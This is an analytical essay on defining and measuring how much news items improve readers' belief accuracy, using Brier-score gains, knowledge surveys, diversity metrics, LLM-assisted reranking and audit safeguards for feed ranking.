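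For clickbait and tabloid-style videos, then, quality and business seem to conflict over weeks but not over years. People tire of such content, so a platform gains by showing less of it. This reasoning is much weaker for accuracy, because a reader who enjoys a slanted article and never learns what it left out has no reason to tire of the platform, however long the test runs. Removing reshares made Facebook's feed more reliable but its users less knowledgeable, which also shows that a platform that gave up revenue to add source quality to its ranking formula might not even end up with better-informed users.

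## How could informativeness be defined and measured?

In the European experiment on following news accounts, people learned a little about current events but didn't feel better informed. A platform that wants to inform its users therefore has to find out what they believe and compare it with the facts. Informativeness can be defined as how much an item improves the accuracy of its reader's beliefs on questions that matter.

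The idea has a precedent in philosophy. Goldman (1999), in *Social Epistemology*, proposes judging social practices by whether they raise people's confidence in true statements. A rise in someone's confidence from 0.40 to 0.80 is a gain if the statement is true and a loss if it is false. Goldman prefers this to judging practices by how much agreement they produce, since people can agree on something false, such as that the earth is flat.

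### Building the measure

To get from this idea to a score for a news item, researchers could:

1. Choose a set of statements that are definitely true or false, such as "The town had fewer burglaries last year than ten years earlier". Someone must know the answer already or be able to find it out later.
2. Give each statement a weight, w, for how much it matters.
3. Ask readers how likely each statement is to be true, before they see the item (p) and after (q).
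4. Calculate how much closer to the truth the item moved them.

For one reader and one item, the formula is:

Gain = sum over statements of w × [(y − p)² − (y − q)²]

Here y is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The squared gap between a probability and y is the Brier score, so the gain is the reader's error before reading minus their error after. An item's informativeness is its average gain among the people who would see it.

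Squaring the error makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule, which means that honest reporting gives the best expected score. Someone who thinks a statement is 60% likely to be true expects a squared error of 0.24 if they say so (0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36) and 0.40 if they claim to be certain. Goldman's measure counts a person's confidence in whichever answer is true, so the same person would expect to score 0.52 by answering honestly and 0.60 by claiming certainty. A platform that used Goldman's measure would favour items that make readers more certain than the evidence justifies.

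### Three true stories

Suppose the statement about burglaries is true and a reader gives it a probability of 0.4. The table compares three accurate items, with every weight set to 1.

| Item | True statement | Before | After | Error before | Error after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report on ten years of crime figures | Burglaries are down on ten years ago | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.04 | +0.32 |
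| Interview with a family who were burgled | Burglaries are down on ten years ago | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.64 | −0.28 |
| Story about the mayor's campaign | The mayor is standing again | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.0025 | 0.0009 | +0.0016 |

All three are entirely true, so a score for accuracy alone would rank them equally. The new measure puts the crime figures far ahead and gives the interview a negative score.

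The interview misleads because the reader takes it as stronger evidence than it is. A newspaper could find a burgled family in almost any year, so the interview is about equally likely to appear whether or not burglaries have fallen, and the reader should have kept their probability of a fall at 0.4. To drop to 0.2, they must have treated the interview as 2.7 times more likely to appear if burglaries hadn't fallen. Goldman reports that he and Moshe Shaked proved that new evidence improves people's accuracy on average if they judge these likelihoods correctly. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018) gives a related result for proper scoring rules: among people who start from the same assumptions, those with more information can expect better scores. This suggests that the newspaper could print the ten-year figures beside the interview, as an alternative to the interview being demoted.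 The two together might well improve the reader's accuracy.

The weights can change the order, though the mayor's story would need 200 times the weight of the crime figures to rank equally with them. The interview's rank is more sensitive to the weights. Suppose the interview also mentions that most of the town's burglars get in through unlocked doors or windows, and raises the reader's probability for that true statement from 0.5 to 0.9, for a gain of 0.24.

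| Weight on the burglary trend | Weight on how burglars get in | Interview's total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | −0.32 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.04 |
| 1 | 2 | +0.20 |

Someone thinking about the police budget would probably care more about the trend, while someone going on holiday would care more about the windows. *Epistemic Value Theory and Social Epistemology* argues that the value of a true belief should depend on how interested we are in the question. That leaves open whether to weight questions by how curious readers are about them or by how much readers would benefit from knowing the answers. Weighting by curiosity could easily put celebrity weddings above vaccine safety.

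Averages also hide differences between readers. Olsson (2011), in *A Simulation Approach to Veritistic Social Epistemology*, repeats an example of Goldman's in which four people change their confidence in a true statement: one goes from 0.40 to 0.70, one from 0.70 to 0.90, one from 0.90 to 0.60 and one from 0.20 to 0.80. The average gain is 0.20 on Goldman's measure and, by coincidence, also 0.20 on the Brier score. But the person who started at 0.90 ended up worse informed, so a platform that personalises its feed should show the item to the others first.

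### Truthful answers that tell you nothing

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tested early language models on 817 questions written to invite common misconceptions, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. They counted an answer as truthful if it avoided asserting anything false. A model that answered "No comment" every time would therefore be perfectly truthful, so they scored informativeness separately.

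The best model in TruthfulQA's main experiment was truthful on 58% of questions, but both truthful and informative on only 21%. A person with internet access was truthful on 94% and both on 87%. Larger models were generally less truthful and more informative. These results are dated, since the models were far weaker than those of late 2026, but the distinction between truthfulness and informativeness applies just as well to a feed of nothing but correct football results. However, TruthfulQA could count a false answer as informative if it addressed the question, and 42% of the best model's answers were both false and informative. The Brier measure would normally give such an answer a negative score, because people who believe the answer move further from the truth.

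### Fair questions and honest answers

A question bank that contains mostly true statements would reward items for making readers gullible. Suppose an item teaches readers nothing but makes them more trusting, so that the probability they assign to every statement rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Their score improves by 0.21 on each true statement and worsens by 0.39 on each false one. If 80% of the statements are true, the average gain is 0.09 and the item appears informative. If half are true, the average is correctly a loss of 0.09.

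Some important statements are not yet known to be true or false. Olsson suggests calculating the gain if the statement is true and the gain if it is false, then weighting each by its probability. If experts think a statement is 90% likely, moving a reader's estimate from 0.4 to 0.8 has an expected gain of 0.9 × 0.32 − 0.1 × 0.48, or 0.24. This works well when the probability comes from solid data, such as how common a disease is. For the origin of Covid, the result would depend on whose estimate the researchers used.

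Researchers also need readers to report their beliefs honestly, and small payments can help. In *The Fake News Effect* (2020), participants judged whether a message came from a source that always told the truth or one that never did. A participant who gave a probability of a that the source was truthful earned 100 × (1 − (1 − a)²) points if it was and 100 × (1 − a²) points if it was not. Someone who is 80% sure that the source is truthful therefore expects 84 points for reporting 80% and 80 points for reporting 100%. Half the participants also guessed the answer to a factual question before and after they read the message, which is close to the comparison the measure needs.

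Payments don't guarantee honest answers. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) points out that most such rules assume people care only about their average winnings, and value money equally whichever answer is true. Under the rule above, answering 0.5 earns a certain 75 points, so a cautious person may move their answers towards 0.5. If the reader of the crime report moved both answers halfway there, the measured gain would be 0.18 instead of 0.32. Researchers can partly solve this by paying in chances to win a fixed prize, but they must still assume that people value the prize equally whichever answer is true.

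### Would it change a decision?

An economist might object that beliefs matter only if they affect what people do. In *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, Frankel and Kamenica (2019) call a measure of information valid if it equals the value of news in some decision problem. Squared error fits a problem in which someone must state a probability and is penalised by the square of their error, but most decisions don't take that form.

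Suppose the reader will buy a burglar alarm unless they think it at least 50% likely that burglaries are down. The crime figures raise their estimate from 0.4 to 0.8, which saves them the cost of the alarm. The interview lowers it from 0.4 to 0.2, but they would have bought the alarm anyway, so the interview did no harm for this decision. According to *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024), when people choose among a limited number of options, news that barely moves a belief is worthless unless the belief was already close to the point where their choice would change.

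Scoring items this way would miss effects that build up. Suppose the reader later sees a weaker report, which triples the odds they give to burglaries being down. Without the interview, the report would raise their probability from 0.4 to 0.67, and they wouldn't buy the alarm. With the interview, it raises their probability only from 0.2 to 0.43, and they buy it. The interview changes their decision, but only in combination with the later report.

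Decision value also gives strange results for political news. A single vote hardly ever decides an election, so information about the candidates has almost no decision value for one voter, although it matters a great deal if millions of voters have it. Decisions are therefore probably more useful for weighting questions than for scoring items. A question deserves more weight if a mistake about it would lead many people to act differently.

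### Tests of news knowledge

Other researchers measure people's overall knowledge of the news rather than what they learned from any one item. Angelucci and Prat (2024), in *Is Journalistic Truth Dead?*, ran 11 surveys with about 15,000 Americans between 2019 and 2022. Their main contribution is a fixed procedure for choosing the questions. Each week, a panel of three journalists picked the five most important stories from about 80 Reuters reports on national politics. At the end of the month, they chose the top three about the federal government from these. Researchers mixed those three with three false statements, which came from the fact-checking site Snopes or were written by the journalists. Participants had 60 seconds to pick the three true ones, and earned a dollar if they got them all right.

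Angelucci and Prat then used a statistical model to estimate how confident people were. Given a typical pair of one true and one false story, 47% would give odds of at least nine to one in favour of the true story, 3% would be that confident in the false one, and half would be less sure either way. Age, education, income, sex and ethnicity together made a difference of 18 percentage points to the chance of picking the true story. Whether the story flattered the person's own party made a difference of about 2 points.

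Such results depend heavily on the choice of questions. Angelucci and Prat cite a 1993 study in which 65% of people remembered a trip to Europe by President Bush, but only 14% remembered a debate in Congress about health insurance. A researcher could make the public look well or badly informed by choosing one kind of story or the other. The fixed procedure still relies on the journalists' judgement, and Angelucci and Prat don't claim that it's objective, but it makes clear whose judgement is being used.

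Their test is a good model for auditing a feed, but recognising that an event happened requires little understanding. Someone who knew that the Senate had acquitted Trump but misunderstood the charges would get full marks. People may also agree on such facts but disagree about what they mean. Angelucci told the American Economic Association that "we draw completely different conclusions" from them, and that this would be much harder to fix.

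### Questions about the future

Researchers could also ask for forecasts, such as whether the county will report more burglaries this year than last. Nobody can look up the answer, and people who distrust each other can agree in advance which source will settle it. Before the Los Angeles primary, for example, supporters of both sides might have accepted the county's certified count as final. That agreement would have been much harder to get once posts claiming fraud had spread.

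The disadvantages are delay and luck. Suppose the true chance that burglaries will rise is 70%, and a good article moves a reader's estimate from 50% to 70%. If burglaries rise, the reader gains 0.16, and if they don't, the reader loses 0.24. The average is a gain of 0.04, but three times in ten the article will seem to have misled people. Asking more readers doesn't help, because their estimates are all scored against the same outcome. To measure the average gain to within a standard error of 0.02, researchers would need about 84 separate questions of this kind.

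Instead of waiting for the outcome, researchers can score forecasts against a stand-in for the truth, such as the median of other people's forecasts. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews the evidence. In one experiment, this kind of scoring improved people's judgements of unlikely events about as much as the Brier score did. In another, on the box-office takings of Australian films, people paid for being close to the median did better than chance, but much worse than when researchers compared their answers with the actual takings. The films also differed, which may explain some of the gap. A median also can't correct an error that most people share.

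### Measuring variety

Many developers of news recommenders have aimed for diversity instead of belief accuracy. *RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2022) defines diversity as the distance between two mixes of articles, for example the mix of viewpoints in a feed and the mix among everything available. The distance is 0 if the mixes are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Articles higher in the feed count for more because people are more likely to read them. If one local story is followed by two national ones, with weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, local news gets about 55% of the total weight instead of a third.

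The distance a publisher should aim for depends on its idea of democracy. Vrijenhoek and colleagues use four models of democracy from political theory. The last column shows each model applied to an invented case in which 70% of the available articles support a new tax and 30% oppose it.

| Model | Purpose of the news | Target for the feed |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Personal development and autonomy | None |
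| Participatory | Helping people act as citizens | 70% for, 30% against |
| Deliberative | Debate between different views on equal terms | 50% each |
| Critical | Challenging the status quo | Mostly against |

The publisher has to choose a model. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) likewise notes that the scores aren't good or bad in themselves. Once someone has chosen the targets, software can meet them. *D-RDW* (2025) presents such a recommender, which performed best on nearly all of the RADio measures but predicted clicks poorly.

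None of these measures depends on whether the articles are true. If half the articles in a feed said that a vaccine was safe and half falsely said that it killed healthy people, the feed would meet the deliberative target perfectly. Diversity is more useful for questions where belief accuracy doesn't apply, such as whether vaccination should be compulsory. A platform could reasonably use both measures, each for the questions it suits.

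### From a panel to a ranking

To use the belief measure in a feed, a platform would need more than a formula. A workable system might run as follows:

1. A panel of paid volunteers agrees to see some items chosen at random and to answer questions about what they believe.
2. Researchers compare the errors of people who saw an item with the errors of similar people who didn't.
3. Engineers train a model on these results to predict the gain from new items.
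4. The platform adds the prediction to its value model.
5. Auditors test users on questions that the engineers have never seen.
6. A holdout group keeps the old ranking for at least a year.

The random comparison matters because people who choose to read about crime differ from people who don't. It also lets researchers question some people only afterwards, since asking everyone about burglaries beforehand might make them read the item more carefully than they normally would.

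POPROX, a live news recommender with a long-term group of users, is a research platform of roughly this kind. Higley, Burke and colleagues (2025) describe building it in *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us*. They found surprising gaps in the published research, even on features common in commercial news apps, so building a system that also measures beliefs would probably take a good deal of trial and error.

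No platform could test every item properly. Suppose an item lowers readers' average error by 0.02, and individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.25. Reliably detecting that effect, which is 0.08 standard deviations, would take about 2,450 people in each group. The model therefore has to learn what informative items have in common from thousands of items with a few readers each. The study of vaccine headlines on Facebook used a similar approach. Nobody knows how well changes in belief accuracy could be predicted, and one platform's weak predictions of survey answers are a reason not to expect too much.

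The prediction would be one more term in the value model, and someone would have to choose its weight. An outside group could also apply the prediction without access to the value model. *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection* (2026) describes a method that takes a finished feed and moves posts from credible sources up while keeping the order as close as possible to the original. It measures closeness by adding up how many places each post moves. Moving the fifth post to the top gives a total of 8, four for that post and one for each of the four it passes. The method uses ratings of sources, but predicted gains could replace them.

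The audits and the holdout are meant to catch a failure that has happened before. Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics* reconstructs how Facebook tried to improve users' well-being in 2018. The company chose "meaningful social interactions" as a proxy, asked a panel of thousands which interactions were meaningful, trained a model on the answers and used its predictions in the ranking. A related change to videos cut time on Facebook by about 5%, or 50 million hours a day, so the company was willing to accept less use of its product in pursuit of the new goal. But it never published an evaluation of whether well-being improved.

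The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) proposes that platforms run holdouts of 12 months or more, publish the combined results and let an independent auditor check them. The auditor would need to examine how the company treats the holdout group, because a company could make its new ranking look better than it is by no longer updating that group's models. The proposal already includes retention, surveys and measures of harm, and a test of belief accuracy would fit easily alongside them.

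### Can a few days stand in for a year?

A platform that makes dozens of ranking changes a year can't wait twelve months for each result. It could use the gain measured after a day to predict the gain after a year. Suppose past experiments showed that a fifth of the first-day gain usually remains after a year. If a new ranking improves belief accuracy by 0.03 after a day, the predicted gain after a year is 0.006.

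This prediction is sound if the change affects beliefs a year later only through its effect on beliefs on the first day, and if knowledge fades as it did in the past experiments. Angelucci and Prat found that people's chance of success on a typical pair of stories fell by 2–3 percentage points with each month that passed, so knowledge of major events fades fairly slowly. But the media keep covering those events, and knowledge from a one-off report may fade much faster.

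Readers may also forget some items faster than others. Suppose one reader sees the crime figures and another sees the interview. After a day, their combined gain is 0.32 − 0.28, or +0.04. A month later, the first reader has forgotten most of the figures, and their estimate has slipped back from 0.8 to 0.5. The second still remembers the frightened family, and their estimate has moved from 0.2 to 0.25. The combined effect is now about −0.09. If people generally remember vivid stories longer than statistics, a ranking could pass a one-day test and still leave them worse informed.

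The prediction also fails if the change works by some other route. Users might find the new feed dull and leave, or publishers might start writing for it. The old relationship may also break down once engineers begin to optimise for one-day gains, as Goodhart's law suggests. The best protection is to keep running some changes for the full year, including a few that looked bad at first, so that the platform can find out which early failures would have recovered.

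### Putting the goal into words

With language models, engineers can describe a ranking goal in ordinary language instead of training a model for it. Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) tested this on YouTube recommendations in *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*. They reconstructed the 30 videos that YouTube suggested beside each video in real viewing histories, and built 9,848 test cases from the histories of 97 American adults. They then had three language models reorder the suggestions under two sets of instructions. The first was only to match what the person had been watching. The second was also to favour a broader range of topics and political views, and to rank conspiratorial or extreme content lower.

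The table shows how often a conspiratorial or extreme video ranked above one that was neither, for people with right-leaning histories. A random order would give 0.50, and YouTube's own order gave 0.48.

| Instructions | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.6 Sol | Qwen3.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the viewing history | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Match it, broaden it and demote extreme content | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.29 |

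The longer instructions clearly worked, especially with the two newer models. They made the suggestions less similar to what people watched next than the simple instructions did, but no less similar than YouTube's own order. Matching YouTube's order is easy, because it did no better than chance on this measure. The instruction to broaden people's political range was less successful. It produced lists that were more varied than those that only matched people's viewing history, but no more varied than YouTube's.

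The labels were also unreliable. Two people judged which videos were conspiratorial or extreme, and their agreement was only 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o-mini then labelled the rest. In a check against the final human judgements, 38% of the videos it flagged were neither conspiratorial nor extreme. Nobody watched videos from the reordered lists, so the study can't show whether reordering affects beliefs.

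It does show that a platform could change its goal by editing a paragraph. An engineer could instruct a model to favour whatever would most improve a reader's accuracy about local crime, and the model would produce a plausible ranking. Whether readers learned more would depend on how well the model predicted their beliefs and reactions. The panel could test those predictions before anyone relied on them.

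### Who picks the questions?

Whoever writes the question bank can favour one side even if every answer in it is correct. A bank full of questions about crimes by immigrants would reward very different articles from one full of questions about the taxes immigrants pay. Angelucci and Prat reply that a published procedure makes the bias visible. That is a good start, but a platform would act on the results as well as report them.

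As a safeguard, groups with different politics could each set their own weights, and the platform could promote an item only if it produces a gain under every group's weights. In the earlier example, the interview loses 0.04 with equal weights and gains 0.20 if the question of how burglars get in counts double. If two groups chose those weights, the platform would not promote the interview. This borrows the idea of bridging, but the groups would judge which questions matter rather than which answers are true, so neither could veto a fact directly. A group could still block facts indirectly by giving awkward questions no weight, which is a reason to set a minimum weight for each question.

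Ekstrand and colleagues want the people affected to be co-designers, and object that designers usually ask people only to react to ideas the designers already have. That criticism would apply to a panel that has no say in the questions it answers. Partnership on AI raises the practical difficulty that nobody knows how a platform would ask a billion people what to optimise for. A few hundred people chosen at random could discuss the weights instead, but a group that small would represent small minorities poorly.

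### Teaching to the test

A ranking trained on 200 questions might learn to promote articles that happen to answer those 200, which the hidden questions are meant to detect. If users' errors fall by 0.05 on the training questions and by 0.01 on hidden questions drawn from the same bank, about four-fifths of the improvement is specific to the training questions. Researchers would need to replace both sets often, since the questions will leak or go out of date. Hidden questions can't detect gaps in the bank itself. If it contains nothing about foreign affairs, a feed could drop the subject and still pass every audit.

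Publishers will adapt too, and some of their changes would help readers. For example, a newspaper might add ten-year figures to its crime stories to get a better score. The Brier score also gives a publisher no reason to mislead readers so that it can correct them later. If it first lowered a reader's probability for a true claim from 0.4 to 0.2 and then raised it to 0.8, it would lose 0.28 and gain 0.60. The total of 0.32 is what it would have gained by telling the reader the truth at once. But if it could spread the error through a website it secretly owned, it would keep the whole 0.60.

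Publishers might also learn which phrases raise the prediction model's scores, and fill their articles with statistics that nobody takes in. The model would then predict gains that readers don't get. A platform can catch this by continuing to test a random sample of new items on the panel, and it will need to test more often when publishers stand to earn more from a high score. Rigging the panel would be harder than rigging likes, because researchers choose its members and the items they see.

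### Who decides what people should believe?

The measure covers only questions that have answers. A feed optimised for it alone would give no weight to satire, moral argument or a good essay about grief. The risk identified by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes applies here, as it does to engagement. The natural remedy is to apply the score only to news about current affairs and give it moderate weight, so that it breaks ties between items that people would be content to read anyway.

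Privacy is a more serious difficulty. To personalise the predictions, a platform would have to estimate what each user believes about vaccines, immigration and other subjects, including users who never agreed to tell it. It could avoid this by predicting only the average gain across all readers and using that as an ordinary quality score. But then it couldn't tell who already knew the answer, so someone who was certain that burglaries had fallen would get the crime figures as often as someone who was badly wrong.

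The strongest objection is that whoever controls the system could use it to indoctrinate people. In the formula, informing differs from indoctrinating only in y, the answer that the system treats as true. If a government replaced y with its preferred answers, the same panel and model would find the articles that best spread them. Hackenburg and colleagues have already shown that a model can pick the more persuasive of several messages. A tool that did this for every item in a feed, for billions of people, would be very valuable to anyone who could take it over.

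Feeds already change beliefs. X's algorithm shifted some people's political views within seven weeks, although no published formula included those views. Defenders can cite this, but it is a weak argument for building a better instrument of persuasion, because an algorithm that shifts people's views by accident is less useful to a censor than one that lets its operator specify the correct answer.

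Some protections would limit the danger. A platform could publish each question after use, with its answer and the evidence for it, and could prefer questions for which rival groups had agreed beforehand on a source that would settle the answer. It could let users choose a feed without the belief term. It could also stop at step two and publish the panel's results without using them to rank content. Outsiders would then learn which feeds and publishers leave people better informed, and the company wouldn't need a model that predicts how to change each user's mind.
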